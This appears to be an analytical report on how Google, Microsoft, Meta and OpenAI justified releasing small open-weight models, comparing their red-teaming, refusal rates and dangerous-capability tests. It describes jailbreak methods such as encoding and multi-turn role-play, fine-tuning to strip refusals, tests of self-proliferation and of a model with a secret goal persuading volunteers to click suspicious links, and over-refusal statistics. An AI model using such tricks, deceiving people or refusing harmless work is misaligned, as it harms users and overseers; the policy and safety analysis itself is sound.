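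Another objection is that each release makes the next one look safer. Once a company publishes a model, other companies can count it among the models that are "already available". If every release adds a little risk, and every company compares its model only with those already available, each can honestly call its own contribution negligible while the total risk keeps growing. For example, 35 releases that each raised the risk by 2% would double it.

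The baseline does grow in this way. Google released Gemma in February 2024, and Microsoft released Phi-3 in April. To compare Phi-3's risks with those of other open models, Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, ran the same tests on Gemma 7B, Mixtral and Llama 3.

A defender of the companies has two good replies. First, a model can raise the total only if it offers something new. If Gemma 2B is worse than existing open models at every harmful task, publishing it adds nothing, and neither does publishing ten more like it. The objection then applies to companies that publish the strongest open models rather than small ones. Second, a company controls only its own releases. If Google had withheld Gemma, the larger models would still have been available.

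The first reply works if the baseline is the best open model of any size, but less well if it is the best model that runs on a phone, because the companies promote each new small model for doing more on the same hardware. The second reply is true for each company separately, but every company can use it at once. It may therefore justify a single release, but not a general policy of releasing whatever is slightly better than the last model.

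One remedy would be to measure each new model against a fixed baseline, such as the open models available in February 2024, as well as against the current baseline. Google did not do this in any of its Gemma reports.

Google also wrote in the second and third reports that it had not yet been told of any malicious use of Gemma. This is weak evidence of safety, because Google does not see the prompts when a model runs on someone else's computer, and a scam victim usually cannot tell which model wrote the message.

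### "Smaller and less capable"

Meta based its safety argument for Llama 3.2 on the models' limited capabilities. In the model card, it described the 1B and 3B models as "smaller and less capable derivatives of Llama 3.1" and applied test results from larger Llama 3.1 models to them.

For weapons, Meta had tested whether using the 70B and 405B models could meaningfully increase a person's ability to plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack. For cyberattacks, it had run two studies on the 405B model. One examined whether people hack more skilfully or quickly with the model's help, and the other whether the model could carry out a ransomware attack on its own. Meta wrote that it had "determined" that the weapons tests also applied to the small models, but only that it "broadly" believed this about the cyberattack tests.

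The companies reasoned that if a model with 405 billion parameters gives an attacker no meaningful help, one with 1.23 billion, about 0.3% as many, should not either. This is a sensible way to save effort, and it is probably right about weapons, because planning an attack with them takes a lot of specialist knowledge, which is what small models lack most.

The argument holds only if the large model did badly on the tests and the small model is weaker at the same tasks. The Llama 3.2 card describes what the studies investigated but not what they found, so readers have to look for the results in Meta's publications on Llama 3.1. The card has better evidence for the second condition, since the small models score lower on most general tests. The 3B model almost equalled Llama 3.1 8B on one test of tool use (67.0 against 67.1) and did slightly better at summarizing (19.0 against 17.2), but those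 results compare it with an 8-billion-parameter model, not with the 405B.

#### What the inference leaves out

Tests of a large model can put an upper limit on what a small one is able to do, but they do not show whether the small one is more willing to answer harmful requests. Meta acknowledged in the same card that systems built on smaller models will have "a different alignment profile" and a different balance between safety and helpfulness. It told developers to check that their own systems were safe enough, and suggested a lightweight guard model for phones.

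In Microsoft's tests of Phi-3, refusal rates did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Haider and colleagues gave the models 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a public set of test questions. The 3.8-billion-parameter model refused 75% of them, the 7-billion one 96.5%, and the 14-billion one 79%. In Google's tests, human raters compared the safety of Gemma 2's answers with GPT-4o's, and the smallest Gemma 2 did about as well as the largest. Developers therefore have to test refusals separately for each model size.

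The inference also leaves out fine-tuning, which can make a small model better than a much larger one at a narrow task. Li and colleagues found this when they trained models to extract calendar events and do other routine tasks. A model that is weaker overall could therefore become stronger at one harmful task. This is more plausible for sorting stolen emails or writing scam messages than for designing a weapon, because the first two require little stored knowledge. Meta did not mention testing its small models after they had been fine-tuned for harmful tasks.

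Finally, the tests covered only some of the harms that Meta listed. The relevant heading in the card includes radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, but the uplift tests described there concern only chemical and biological weapons. The tests also did not measure harms such as harassment, for which a weak model may be good enough.

#### Google's version

Google turned the same reasoning into a general rule for Gemma 3. It said thorough tests of a more capable model often provide enough assurance about less capable ones, and that it would test in depth for dangerous capabilities only where a model might pose a heightened risk. It therefore ran a "streamlined set of evaluations" on Gemma 3.

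The rule requires a more capable model that has already passed, and Google did not name one. Gemma 2 was too weak to be that model. Its largest version scored 20.4 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, while the largest Gemma 3 scored 29.7. A Gemini model would be capable enough, but then the assurance depends on why Google considered that model safe. If the Gemini model has a dangerous skill that Google controls with filters on its servers, its passing provides no assurance about an open model with the same skill.

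Google described Gemma 3 27B as comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro across benchmarks. In tests Google had published a year earlier, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved almost twice as many simple hacking challenges as Gemma 2 27B. So Gemma 3 27B may have been much better at hacking than its predecessor, but Google did not publish a result for it.

### Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle

Microsoft put the most emphasis on training its models to behave safely. Haider and colleagues describe a cycle of five stages, which Microsoft repeated several times for the Phi-3 models:

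1. The team collected examples of harmful requests and suitable answers. Some came from public datasets, with new answers written by GPT-4, and others addressed problems that the red team had found.
2. It trained the model on these examples, mixed with ordinary ones so that the model would stay useful.
3. It ran automatic safety tests and chose the most promising versions.
4. A separate red team attacked those versions.
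5. The team identified the remaining weaknesses, which determined what to collect for the next round.

The red team looked for harmful content about current events, phishing and cybersecurity, fairness and bias, hate speech, sexual content, and violence. It imitated two kinds of attacker. The "low-skilled adversary" simply asks for harmful content, in a single message or over a conversation of five or eight turns. The team automated these conversations by having GPT-4 play the attacker. The "intermediate adversary" tries to get around the model's training, for example by encoding the request, using a trick prompt from the internet, or starting with innocent questions and escalating.

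After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average. Microsoft measured this on the red team's prompts, which were designed to provoke harmful answers, so the share of harmful answers was higher than in ordinary use. The reduction may also be somewhat overstated, because the red team's findings guided the training and so in effect prepared the models for this kind of test. A new set of attacks would be a fairer measure.

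In one of Microsoft's automated tests, which used prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, Phi-3-mini still produced at least slightly harmful content in 12.3% of cases. The rate was 11.4% for Gemma 7B and 13.0% for Llama 3 8B, so Phi-3-mini was about as safe as similar models on this test. It was also overcautious, refusing 23% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, while Llama 3 8B refused 2.4%.

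In August 2024 Microsoft released the Phi-3.5 models, and its red team tested the largest one in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The model usually refused direct requests for harmful content and resisted common trick prompts. But when testers drew it into role-play over several turns, it produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

The cycle clearly made the models safer for ordinary users, including people who try a trick they have read about. That is valuable in a phone app, where most users will never change the weights. But both of Microsoft's imagined attackers only talk to the model, and neither retrains it, which open weights make possible. Since the refusals are stored in the weights, someone could try to remove them this way. The 75% reduction measures the behavior of the original model, not of one retrained to remove its refusals. Microsoft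 did not report testing such a retrained model, or testing whether Phi-3 could help with a serious attack.

### Google's tests of Gemma 2

Google tested for dangerous capabilities in 2024 and published the results in *Gemma 2*. The hacking tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a secret piece of text. Google used a public set of 76 relatively easy challenges called InterCode-CTF, 13 challenges of its own, and 13 based on the training site Hack The Box.

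Google also tested the model for self-proliferation, the ability of an AI agent to copy itself to other machines and acquire the money or computing power to keep running. The ten tasks included setting up a language model on a cloud server and installing a Bitcoin wallet. Google counted how many tasks the model completed from start to finish and how many of the 45 intermediate steps it managed.

| Model | InterCode-CTF | Google's own challenges | Hack The Box | Self-proliferation tasks | Self-proliferation steps |
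|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 12 of 76 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 28 of 76 | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 45 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34 of 76 | 1 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 10 | 22 of 45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 of 76 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 10 | 25 of 45 |

Gemma 2 27B solved 45% of the easy hacking challenges but only one of the 26 harder ones. It failed all ten self-proliferation tasks, including the easiest, installing a Bitcoin wallet. But it completed nearly half the steps in those tasks, more than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was until recently Google's most powerful model. Because an agent must complete every step to finish a task, a modest improvement could lead to a sudden rise in completed tasks.

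Google also tested persuasion on human volunteers. The model posed as a learning assistant with a secret goal, and persuaded 34% of participants to click a suspicious link, 9% to look up a researcher's email address and 11% to run unreadable code in their browser. Google attributed these rates partly to the fact that people tend to trust studies on a research platform. Gemma did not differ significantly from the Gemini models, and it was much worse than a human at persuading people of false answers to factual questions. The results still suggest that a model that is poor at hacking can be useful for fraud.

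Google tested Gemma's knowledge of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons with multiple-choice questions and reported that it was "low", without giving a score. It also reported, again without figures, that Gemma 2 broke Google's content policies significantly less often than earlier models. Improvement was less consistent on ToxiGen, a public benchmark that measures toxic language about minority groups, where average toxicity rose from 29.64 for the smallest Gemma 1.1 model to 48.32 for the smallest Gemma 2 model.

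These tests are much more informative than a statement that larger models exist, because they show what the model could and could not do in enough detail for others to compare. But Google ran the hacking, self-proliferation and persuasion tests on the 27-billion-parameter model, so applying the results to the 2B version for phones requires inferring from a larger model to a smaller one, as Meta's argument does. Google also tested the model in the form it planned to publish, and did not report how dangerous Gemma 2 would become if someone fine-tuned it for malicious purposes.

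### OpenAI's test of hostile training

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous a well-resourced attacker could make the model. It trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. To remove refusals, it rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. For biology, it also trained the model to search the web and gave it relevant material from experts. For hacking, it had the model practise on capture-the-flag challenges.

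OpenAI reported that even after this training, the model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below "High" capability in both areas. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's safety policy requires strong safeguards. OpenAI also compared the retrained model with existing open models from Chinese companies. It concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology, but would not substantially advance the frontier.

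With this comparison, OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk instead of assuming it. The baseline can also rise with each release, because the next company may treat a slight increase in biological capability as already available.

OpenAI did the hostile training on gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters and is too large for an ordinary laptop. It did not repeat the training on gpt-oss-20b, the laptop model. Like Meta's, the safety case for the smaller model therefore relies on it being less capable than the larger model that was tested. If the larger model remains below the danger level after expert hostile training, the smaller one probably would too. That is a stronger reason for confidence than Meta's test of a larger model with its refusals intact.

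The result depends on the attacker OpenAI imagined and the methods available in 2025. Someone with better training data or a newer method might get more capability from the same weights.

### Gemma 4

By 2026, Google had stopped making the marginal-risk argument. The sentence about a negligible effect appears in neither the Gemma 4 model card nor the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which the Gemma team at Google DeepMind published in July. Google also left out its earlier statement that it had received no reports of malicious use. It still said that openness can spread the benefits of AI but that companies must weigh this against malicious use.

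Google emphasized testing instead of making the marginal-risk argument. Google DeepMind wrote in the card that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as its closed Gemini models. It tested for sexual content involving children, dangerous content such as instructions for causing real-world harm, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. It reported "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models in every category, "minimal policy violations" at every size, and few unjustified refusals.

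Google ran these tests without safety filters, which is the right choice for open weights because anyone who downloads them can also run them without filters. Google also tested every size, so it did not have to infer the phone models' safety from a larger model's results. On ordinary content safety, this is better evidence than Meta offered for Llama 3.2.

But Google gave no violation rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvements were or how many violations count as minimal. The list of policies is also shorter. The Gemma 2 and 3 lists covered revealing harmful personal information and giving medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. The medical category matters for assistants like Ren's. Neither category is on the Gemma 4 list, but the card presents that list as examples, so Google may still test for both.

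The larger gap concerns dangerous capabilities. The table shows which results Google published for each generation.

| | Gemma 1 (2024) | Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 3 (2025) | Gemma 4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Negligible effect" on risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hacking | – | Scores for the 27B | – | – |
| Self-proliferation | – | Scores for the 27B | – | – |
| Persuasion | – | Scores for the 27B | – | – |
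| Knowledge relevant to weapons | – | "Low", no score | "Low", no score | – |
| Results after hostile training | – | – | – | – |

Google published less about these capabilities as the models improved. On LiveCodeBench, the largest Gemma 4 scored 80.0 and the largest Gemma 3 scored 29.1 in the same comparison. Programming skill is closely related to hacking skill, though not the same, so the results for Gemma 2 are a poor guide to Gemma 4.

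Google may have run the tests without publishing the results. It wrote that it upholds its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on testing advanced models for capabilities that could cause severe harm, and that Gemma gets the same evaluations as Gemini. But the same result can have different consequences for the two, because Google can add a filter or restrict access if it discovers after release that Gemini is better at hacking than it thought, and it cannot do this with Gemma 4.

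Google did not explain why it dropped the marginal-risk sentence, and the omission does not necessarily mean that it withdrew the claim. A shortage of stronger open models is unlikely to be the reason. In the June 2026 Arena rankings in Google's technical report, seven much larger open models scored higher than the largest Gemma 4. By that measure, Google had better grounds for the sentence in 2026 than in 2025, when only one open model ranked above Gemma 3.

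## Were the benefits presented as outweighing the risks, or as removing them?

Google stopped claiming that Gemma had a negligible effect on risk, but it continued to weigh the benefits of release against the risks. Those benefits did not include privacy, speed or offline use. In the launch posts and technical documents for Gemma 1, Phi-3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4, no company argued that these on-device benefits outweigh the danger of misuse or that running a model locally makes misuse less likely. The companies mostly discussed on-device benefits and safety separately.

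### Four ways to relate benefits to safety

A company that publishes a small model can relate the benefits of on-device use to safety in four ways. The sentences in the last column are hypothetical.

| Relation | What the company argues | Wording that would count |
|---|---|---|
| No link | Nothing; benefits and safety measures appear separately | "The model works offline." Elsewhere: "We tested it for harmful content." |
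| Counterweight | Risks remain, but the benefits are larger | "Some people will misuse the model, but private medical advice for millions is worth that risk." |
| Removal | The feature that brings the benefit also makes the model safe | "Because the model runs offline, criminals can do little with it." |
| Substitution | The model is safe, where "safe" means private or secure | "The model is safe, because your data never leaves your phone." |

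To argue that a benefit outweighs the risks, a company has to admit that some risk remains and compare the benefit with it. It is not enough to praise privacy on one page and red-teaming on the next.

A sentence such as "this model is safe because it runs offline" could either claim that a risk has been removed or substitute one risk for another, depending on the danger the writer has in mind. If the writer means that running offline prevents fraud, the claim is false, because a model on a phone can write a scam message offline. If the writer means that the model's provider cannot read the user's messages, the claim is largely true, but it concerns the user's privacy, while the debate about open weights is mainly about the harm users could do to other people.

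A claim that on-device use removes a risk can be true. For example, an agent without a network connection cannot break into a website. But when a model's weights are openly released, anyone who has them can decide whether to connect the model to a network.

This is how the four releases compare:

| Release | Launch post | Technical report or model card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | No link | Counterweight, but the benefits are research, auditing and product development |
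| Phi-3 | No link | No link |
| Llama 3.2 | No link for on-device use, but Meta claims that openness makes deployment safer | No link; Meta treats on-device use as a safety problem to manage |
| Gemma 4 | Substitution: "trust and safety" refers to infrastructure security | Counterweight, but the benefit is openness in general |

### What Google weighed in 2024

Google's technical report *Gemma* comes closest to a formal weighing. Under "Benefits", Google listed applications in science, education and the arts, and lower economic and technical barriers for new companies and independent developers. It also hoped that publishing versions not yet trained to follow instructions would help safety and interpretability researchers. Under "Risks", it listed malicious fine-tuning and unintended behaviour such as toxic answers, invented facts and leaks of personal information. It acknowledged that Gemma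 would lack the filters a company can apply on its own servers.

Google then concluded that the benefit outweighed the risks, because larger systems were already available and Gemma was useful for "research, auditing and downstream product development". On-device use is only a small part of this argument. Google mentioned under "Benefits" that it was releasing two sizes to suit different environments, and elsewhere in the report that the smaller one was for ordinary processors and devices. The assessment did not mention private data, fast answers or offline use. Even one sentence there about any of them would have made on-device use one of the benefits weighed against the risks.

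On the same day, Google said in *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* that it releases models only when the benefits are significant and the risks of misuse are "low or can be mitigated". This test differs somewhat from the one in the technical report, because a large benefit cannot make up for a large risk that nobody can reduce. Suppose a model would help thousands of clinics but also give fraudsters a powerful new tool. It might pass the technical report's test if the clinics benefited enough, but it would fail the blog post's test unless Google could limit the fraud.

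In the blog post, Google also attributed the main benefit and the main risk to the lack of restrictions in an open-source licence, which gives users "full creative autonomy" but can be dangerous in the hands of a malicious actor. The benefits it considered for Gemma were research, innovation and access to AI technology, and it said it had also considered "what access was needed to support these use cases". That question is also worth asking about the on-device rationale. Private or offline use requires a model on the device, and Google was already supplying one in locked form with Gemini Nano.

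The Gemma 1 launch post, *Gemma*, does not weigh benefits against risks. Its safety section, which AI Singapore's *Google introduces new state-of-the-art open models* (2024) reproduces under the heading "Responsible by design", covers filtering personal information out of the training data, training for responsible behaviour, red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities. Google did not connect these measures to the models' ability to run on laptops and phones.

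### A fair comparison counts both sides the same way

Google counted the risks of Gemma by what the release would add, but it did not clearly do the same for the benefits. A consistent comparison would be:

net benefit = (benefit with the release − benefit without it) − (harm with the release − harm without it)

In a hypothetical example, existing models provide 1,000 units of benefit and cause 100 units of harm, and a new release raises these totals to 1,010 and 101. The fair comparison is between the 10 units of benefit and the 1 unit of harm that the release adds. If it added only half a unit of benefit, because researchers and companies could already do almost everything with existing models, it would not be worthwhile. Google cited larger systems to show that Gemma added little risk, but those systems could also mean that it added little benefit.

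Google offered a partial answer when it wrote that the release would provide "a wider pool of models" for research on transparency, which suggests that variety is itself valuable. This is plausible for research, because an auditor or interpretability researcher may learn something from every new model, while a scammer needs only one that works. It is less plausible for product development, where a company usually wants one good model.

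On-device benefits would have strengthened Google's case here, because a larger model on a server cannot work offline on a phone. But Google would then have to compare Gemma with other small models on risk too, and assess what Gemma adds for someone who wants to misuse a private, portable model. It would also have to subtract the benefits that people could get from locked models such as Gemini Nano.

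Another, simpler explanation for the missing benefits is that Google had already concluded the added risk was negligible. Almost any benefit would outweigh it, so Google didn't need to list them all.

### What Google weighed in 2026

That explanation does not work for Gemma 4, because Google no longer described the risk as negligible. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, it wrote that it shares models only when confident that "the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". This is a higher standard than in 2024, when the benefits only had to outweigh the risks.

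However, Google listed fewer benefits. It said that openness can spread the benefits of AI across society and that an open model shares innovation among developers. It gave no equivalent of the 2024 list of research, auditing and products, and did not present privacy or offline use as a benefit in the safety section. The "Benefits" section of Google DeepMind's model card *Gemma 4 31B* is a single sentence about high-performance models designed for responsible AI development. Readers therefore have neither a detailed account of the benefits nor an estimate of the risks with which to check Google's judgement.

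Google did not argue that on-device benefits outweigh the risks of misuse. A reader could reasonably make that argument by combining the technical report's general claim with the launch post, which contains many of the missing details, including offline use on phones and control over data.

The word "foreseeable" also matters because Google cannot take back the release, and someone may invent a cheaper way to retrain the model next year. A careful weighing would leave a margin for risks nobody has foreseen yet. Perhaps "significantly" is meant to provide that margin, but Google did not explain how large it should be.

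Google also wrote that it must continuously evaluate the benefits against the risk of malicious use, and that it remained committed to monitoring how people use its models. It can count downloads, study public variants and read reports of misuse, but it can use what it learns only when deciding about the next model.

The 2026 assessment also looks weaker because Google no longer claimed to test its open models more strictly. In 2024 it said it had held Gemma to "a higher bar" than its closed models when evaluating the risk of abuse, because open models had fewer available safeguards. For Gemma 4 it claimed "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as for Gemini. Google may not have lowered its standards, since its tests for Gemini may have become much stricter over those two years. But open models still have fewer available safeguards, which was Google's reason for testing them more strictly.

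### "Trust and safety" in the Gemma 4 launch post

The clearest case of substitution is in the Gemma 4 launch post. Under the heading "Built on a foundation of trust and safety", Google wrote that the models undergo "the same rigorous infrastructure security protocols as our proprietary models". It promised companies and "sovereign organizations" a trusted, transparent foundation that meets high standards of security and reliability. The section does not mention harmful answers, misuse or red-teaming. Google used the same text on the Gemma 4 product page under the heading "Safety".

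Infrastructure security usually means protecting the computers and files involved in making a model, so that an intruder cannot steal or alter them. This is useful to a bank that downloads Gemma 4, for example, because the bank wants to know that nobody has tampered with the weights. But a genuine copy can still help its owner write a scam message. Technology companies usually use "trust and safety" to mean preventing abuse, so the heading doesn't match the text that follows it.

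In the model card, Google DeepMind used almost the same wording but referred to safety instead of security, writing that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as its closed models. The card's safety section begins by calling security and provenance (knowing where a model comes from) "paramount" for companies that build on open models, but it then reports tests for hate speech, dangerous instructions and other harmful content. Google therefore did not replace safety with security throughout the release. The substitution affects people who read only the launch post or the product page, probably including many of those deciding whether to use the model.

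Google attributed Gemma 4's security to its own procedures, and did not write that the model is safe because data stays on the phone. It discussed control over data in the section just before, as a benefit of the licence. So this is also not quite the substitution that the on-device rationale would suggest. Evidence that Google's "infrastructure security protocols" include tests for misuse would change the classification, but that would be an unusual meaning of the phrase.

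In 2024, the safety section of the first Gemma launch post described how Google had tried to stop the model from causing harm. Two years later, the corresponding section of the launch post for a much more capable model discussed security instead.

### Microsoft kept the two subjects apart

In the Phi-3 launch post, Microsoft described its safety work under "Safety-first model design" and the advantages of offline use and fast responses under "Unlocking new capabilities", without connecting the two. It cited only its tests, training and reviews as safety work. It could easily have claimed that local processing satisfied "privacy and security", one of the six Responsible AI Standard principles listed in the post, which would have been a step towards presenting on-device use as a substitute for safety work.

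Microsoft's feature article *Tiny but mighty* comes closest to claiming that the benefits removed the risks. It says that the carefully chosen training data that made Phi-3 capable at a size suited to phones also makes unwanted or inappropriate answers less likely. This makes sense, because a model trained on less abuse will probably produce less of it. But the article immediately adds that good data is not sufficient, and describes Microsoft's other safety measures. It also attributes the improvement to the data, not to running the model on a phone.

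The full title of Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) ends with "Locally on Your Phone". The company compressed Phi-3-mini to about 1.8 GB and ran it on an iPhone, fully offline, at more than 12 tokens per second. The safety section describes training and red-teaming but does not mention phone use. Microsoft acknowledged remaining problems with false information, bias and inappropriate content, and told developers to evaluate the model for their own uses. It did not argue that the benefits justified these problems.

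The report discusses one trade-off, which concerns how to train a model rather than whether to release it. Phi-3.5-Vision, a later model that reads images, sometimes solved captchas (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) and described scam images. Microsoft attributed this partly to useful skills such as reading text in pictures, and called it a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Safety training raised the model's score on one public test of harmful image requests from 4.66 to 9.10 out of 10, so Microsoft could reduce the problem without removing the skill. Microsoft would have faced the same trade-off if it had not released the model openly.

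Microsoft also did not mention a trade-off between reliability and privacy. It proposed connecting Phi-3-mini to a search engine to make up for the model's poor memory for facts, and showed a question about the Winter Olympics that the model answered correctly only with search. Searching requires a network connection and usually sends part of the user's question to a search company, so users have to choose between more reliable answers and the offline privacy that running the model on a phone is supposed to provide.

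Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* came closest to linking the benefits with the risks. Its introduction welcomes the "exciting array of on-device generative AI applications" that open small models make possible. The next sentence begins "At the same time" and argues that safety training becomes more important as language models spread into more areas. That is almost the opposite of claiming that on-device use removes the risks, and the passage doesn't present the benefits as outweighing them either.

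### Meta claimed that openness itself is safer

In the Llama 3.2 launch post, Meta described local processing as private and fast in the section introducing its small models. The later section "System level safety" begins with the benefits of openness instead. Meta wrote that an open approach "deploys technology more equitably and safely across society", then introduced new guard models for developers.

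The word "safely" makes this a claim about removing risks, in which the openness that brings the benefits also reduces the risks. Meta did not explain how. One possible reason is that outsiders can find flaws in an open model and help correct them, as they do with open-source software. That works less well for weights, because corrections do not reach existing copies. Another possible reason is that spreading AI widely prevents a few companies from abusing it, but that is a different danger from misuse by individuals. Neither explanation depends on the model being small enough to run on a phone.

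Like Microsoft in its paper, Meta treated on-device use as part of the safety problem rather than a solution to it, and as a reason for extra work on safety. Meta's model card includes a section on "Constrained Environments", such as mobile devices, and recommends lighter safeguards for them.

The card also divides responsibility between Meta and developers in a way that avoids weighing the overall benefits against the risks. Meta said its approach was to build the most helpful models and address "a standard set of harms", leaving developers "in the driver's seat" to set policies for their own products. A developer can judge whether the benefits of one app outweigh its risks, but not whether publishing the weights was worthwhile, because the developer does not see what everyone else does with them. Only Meta could make that decision, and for the most serious risks it relied on the models'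 limited capabilities. The card does not compare the privacy of local use with the remaining danger, so it does not present the benefits as outweighing the risks.

### Privacy as a benefit and as a risk

The companies' safety documents usually discuss privacy as something the model might violate. In the Gemma 4 report, Google warned about personal information in training data and encouraged developers to follow privacy laws. Microsoft tested how well its models avoid revealing details such as phone numbers and email addresses. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium did worse than the smaller Phi-3-mini, scoring 0.824 out of 1 compared with 0.926. Meta's terms of use for Llama 3.2 forbid collecting or inferring private information about others without the right to do so.

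In the launch posts, privacy usually means that the company cannot see the user's prompts, while in the safety documents it means that the model and its users should not reveal other people's private information. Running the model locally helps with the first kind of privacy but can make the second harder to enforce. A jealous person could give a local model their partner's messages and ask it to work out where the partner has been. Because the request would stay on the phone, Meta would have no way to know that anyone had broken its terms.

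Because of this double meaning, a company could answer concerns about privacy violations by saying that data stays on the device, and the answer would sound relevant. None of the four releases does this.

### How the US government used the argument

The US government has also cited privacy as a benefit of open weights, since people can use an open model without sharing their data with a third party. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, made this point in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report that President Biden had requested in an executive order. The agency also argued that open weights let more people take part in AI research and reduce the market power of a few large developers.

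The agency compared these benefits with the marginal risks, including help with weapons and cyberattacks. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at the time, but that restrictions might become appropriate later, and it advised the government to keep monitoring the risks. Keeping data away from a provider was one of several benefits weighed against the risks, but it probably did not determine the outcome. The NTIA's conclusion relied heavily on the shortage of evidence about marginal risk, which would have made restrictions hard to justify even if nobody had mentioned privacy.

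The NTIA was writing mainly about models larger than those typically run on phones. The executive order defined a dual-use foundation model as having at least tens of billions of parameters, which excludes Phi-3-mini, Llama 3.2 3B and the smaller Gemma models. Private use of models that large usually means running them on an organization's own servers.

The Trump administration made a similar argument in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It wrote that many businesses and governments have sensitive data that they cannot send to the vendor of a closed model. It also said open models are valuable to startups and academic researchers, and it wanted American open models to become a worldwide standard. Under the plan, the government would create a supportive environment for open models and let developers decide whether to publish theirs.

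The plan does not weigh the benefit for sensitive data against the risk of misuse. It addresses dangerous capabilities in a separate part, which proposes that the government test the most advanced models for national security risks. By the standard applied to the companies, the plan does not link the benefit to the risks. Protecting sensitive data is also a weaker reason for public weights than it looks, because an organization that cannot send data to a vendor could license a model privately and run it on its own hardware, as Mistral offered with Ministral 3B. Public weights make this cheaper and simpler, and organizations don't have to negotiate with a vendor.

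### Defenders and critics

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an open letter from July 2024. He wrote that many organizations cannot send sensitive data to closed models in the cloud, and that open models solve this because people can run them wherever they like. He then added that open-source software tends to be more secure because it is developed more transparently. The letter moves quickly from data privacy to security, and a reader could take this as an answer to safety concerns in general.

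But Zuckerberg also discussed misuse separately. He argued that outsiders can examine open models for problems, and that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. This is an argument that openness reduces risk, whether or not the models run locally. It is more convincing for attacks on well-defended institutions than for laptop-run scams against pensioners, who lack that computing power.

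*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) connects the privacy benefit of local use to the developer's loss of oversight, which the companies did not do. It lists five features that distinguish open models, including the ability to run them locally and the developer's inability to monitor or moderate their use. It counts local use as a benefit because sensitive data need not go to the developer, but also recognizes that a developer cannot supervise a model running on someone else's computer. Because the benefit and the risk come largely from the same fact, a company cannot claim the benefit in full and treat the risk as unrelated.

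"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" argues that researchers should compare open models with existing technology for each kind of misuse, and finds that most studies had not done so. It does not conclude that developers should keep weights closed. Its approach allows the benefits of private local use to be weighed against the risks, because it requires an estimate of how much the model adds to each.

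Seger and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models may be too dangerous to publish, and that developers should look for other ways to obtain the benefits of openness. For private and offline use, the obvious alternative is a locked model on the device. Their argument does not show that Google should have withheld Gemma 2B, because they were writing about the most capable models. But it does imply that the only on-device benefits that should be weighed against the risks are those that a safer form of release could not provide.

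## Which safeguards are lost when a model runs on the user's device?

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for 500 versions of a fake text message from a bank. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can block the requests, notice the pattern, close the account and keep records for the police. If the model runs on the fraudster's laptop, the provider can do none of this, because it never sees the prompts. It also cannot see the patient notes that a doctor summarizes with the model on their own laptop. The provider would have to read both people's prompts to tell them apart, so it cannot give the doctor complete privacy and still catch the fraudster.

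Wang, He and colleagues (2025) also say in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* that misuse is far harder to trace offline than in the cloud, where requests leave a record. This loss affects locked models as well as open ones. Most of the other losses come from open weights rather than from running the model locally, as the table shows.

| Safeguard | Provider's servers | Locked model on a device | Open weights on a device |
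|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tuning | Works | Works | Works until someone retrains the weights |
| Input and output filters | Provider runs them | Maker can build them in | Only if the developer adds them |
| Monitoring for misuse | Works | Ends if prompts stay on the device | Ends |
| Account bans | Work | Possible, but the maker sees no misuse to act on | End |
| Updates | Reach everyone at once | Reach most devices automatically | Only if someone installs them |
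| Withdrawal | Works | Works on most devices | Existing copies keep working |

### Safety tuning

Safety tuning is part of the weights, so it is kept when the model runs on the user's device. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives a low rate of violations, which Google measured without filters, so someone who runs an unaltered copy on a laptop should get about the same behaviour.

Phone-sized models differ widely in how well this tuning works. Wang and colleagues put 70 plainly harmful, undisguised questions, covering 14 kinds of risk, to 59 models with at most 5 billion parameters. Twenty-two of the models (37.3%) answered more than half. Google's Gemma models and Microsoft's Phi-3 models were among the few that resisted fairly well.

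*SafeTune* (2026) reports an even wider spread among four very small models. Out of 137 prompts meant to draw out harmful content, Qwen3.5 0.8B gave harmful answers to 102, Gemma 3 1B to 74, Llama 3.2 1B to 10 and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B to 8. Gemma did much worse than Wang and colleagues' result suggests, but the two studies used different prompts and judged answers differently, and Gemma 3 1B is only one member of a large family. The safest models were also less helpful, often giving a stock refusal where a safe and useful reply was possible.

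Wang and colleagues found that the strength of a model's refusals seems to depend more on its training data and methods than on its size. In tests reported in *SafetyFlow* (2025), Microsoft's Phi-4-mini gave harmful answers 5.2% of the time, compared with 17.1% for Llama 3.3 70B and 18.8% for Gemma 3 27B. A developer can therefore find a phone-sized model that refuses more reliably than some much larger ones.

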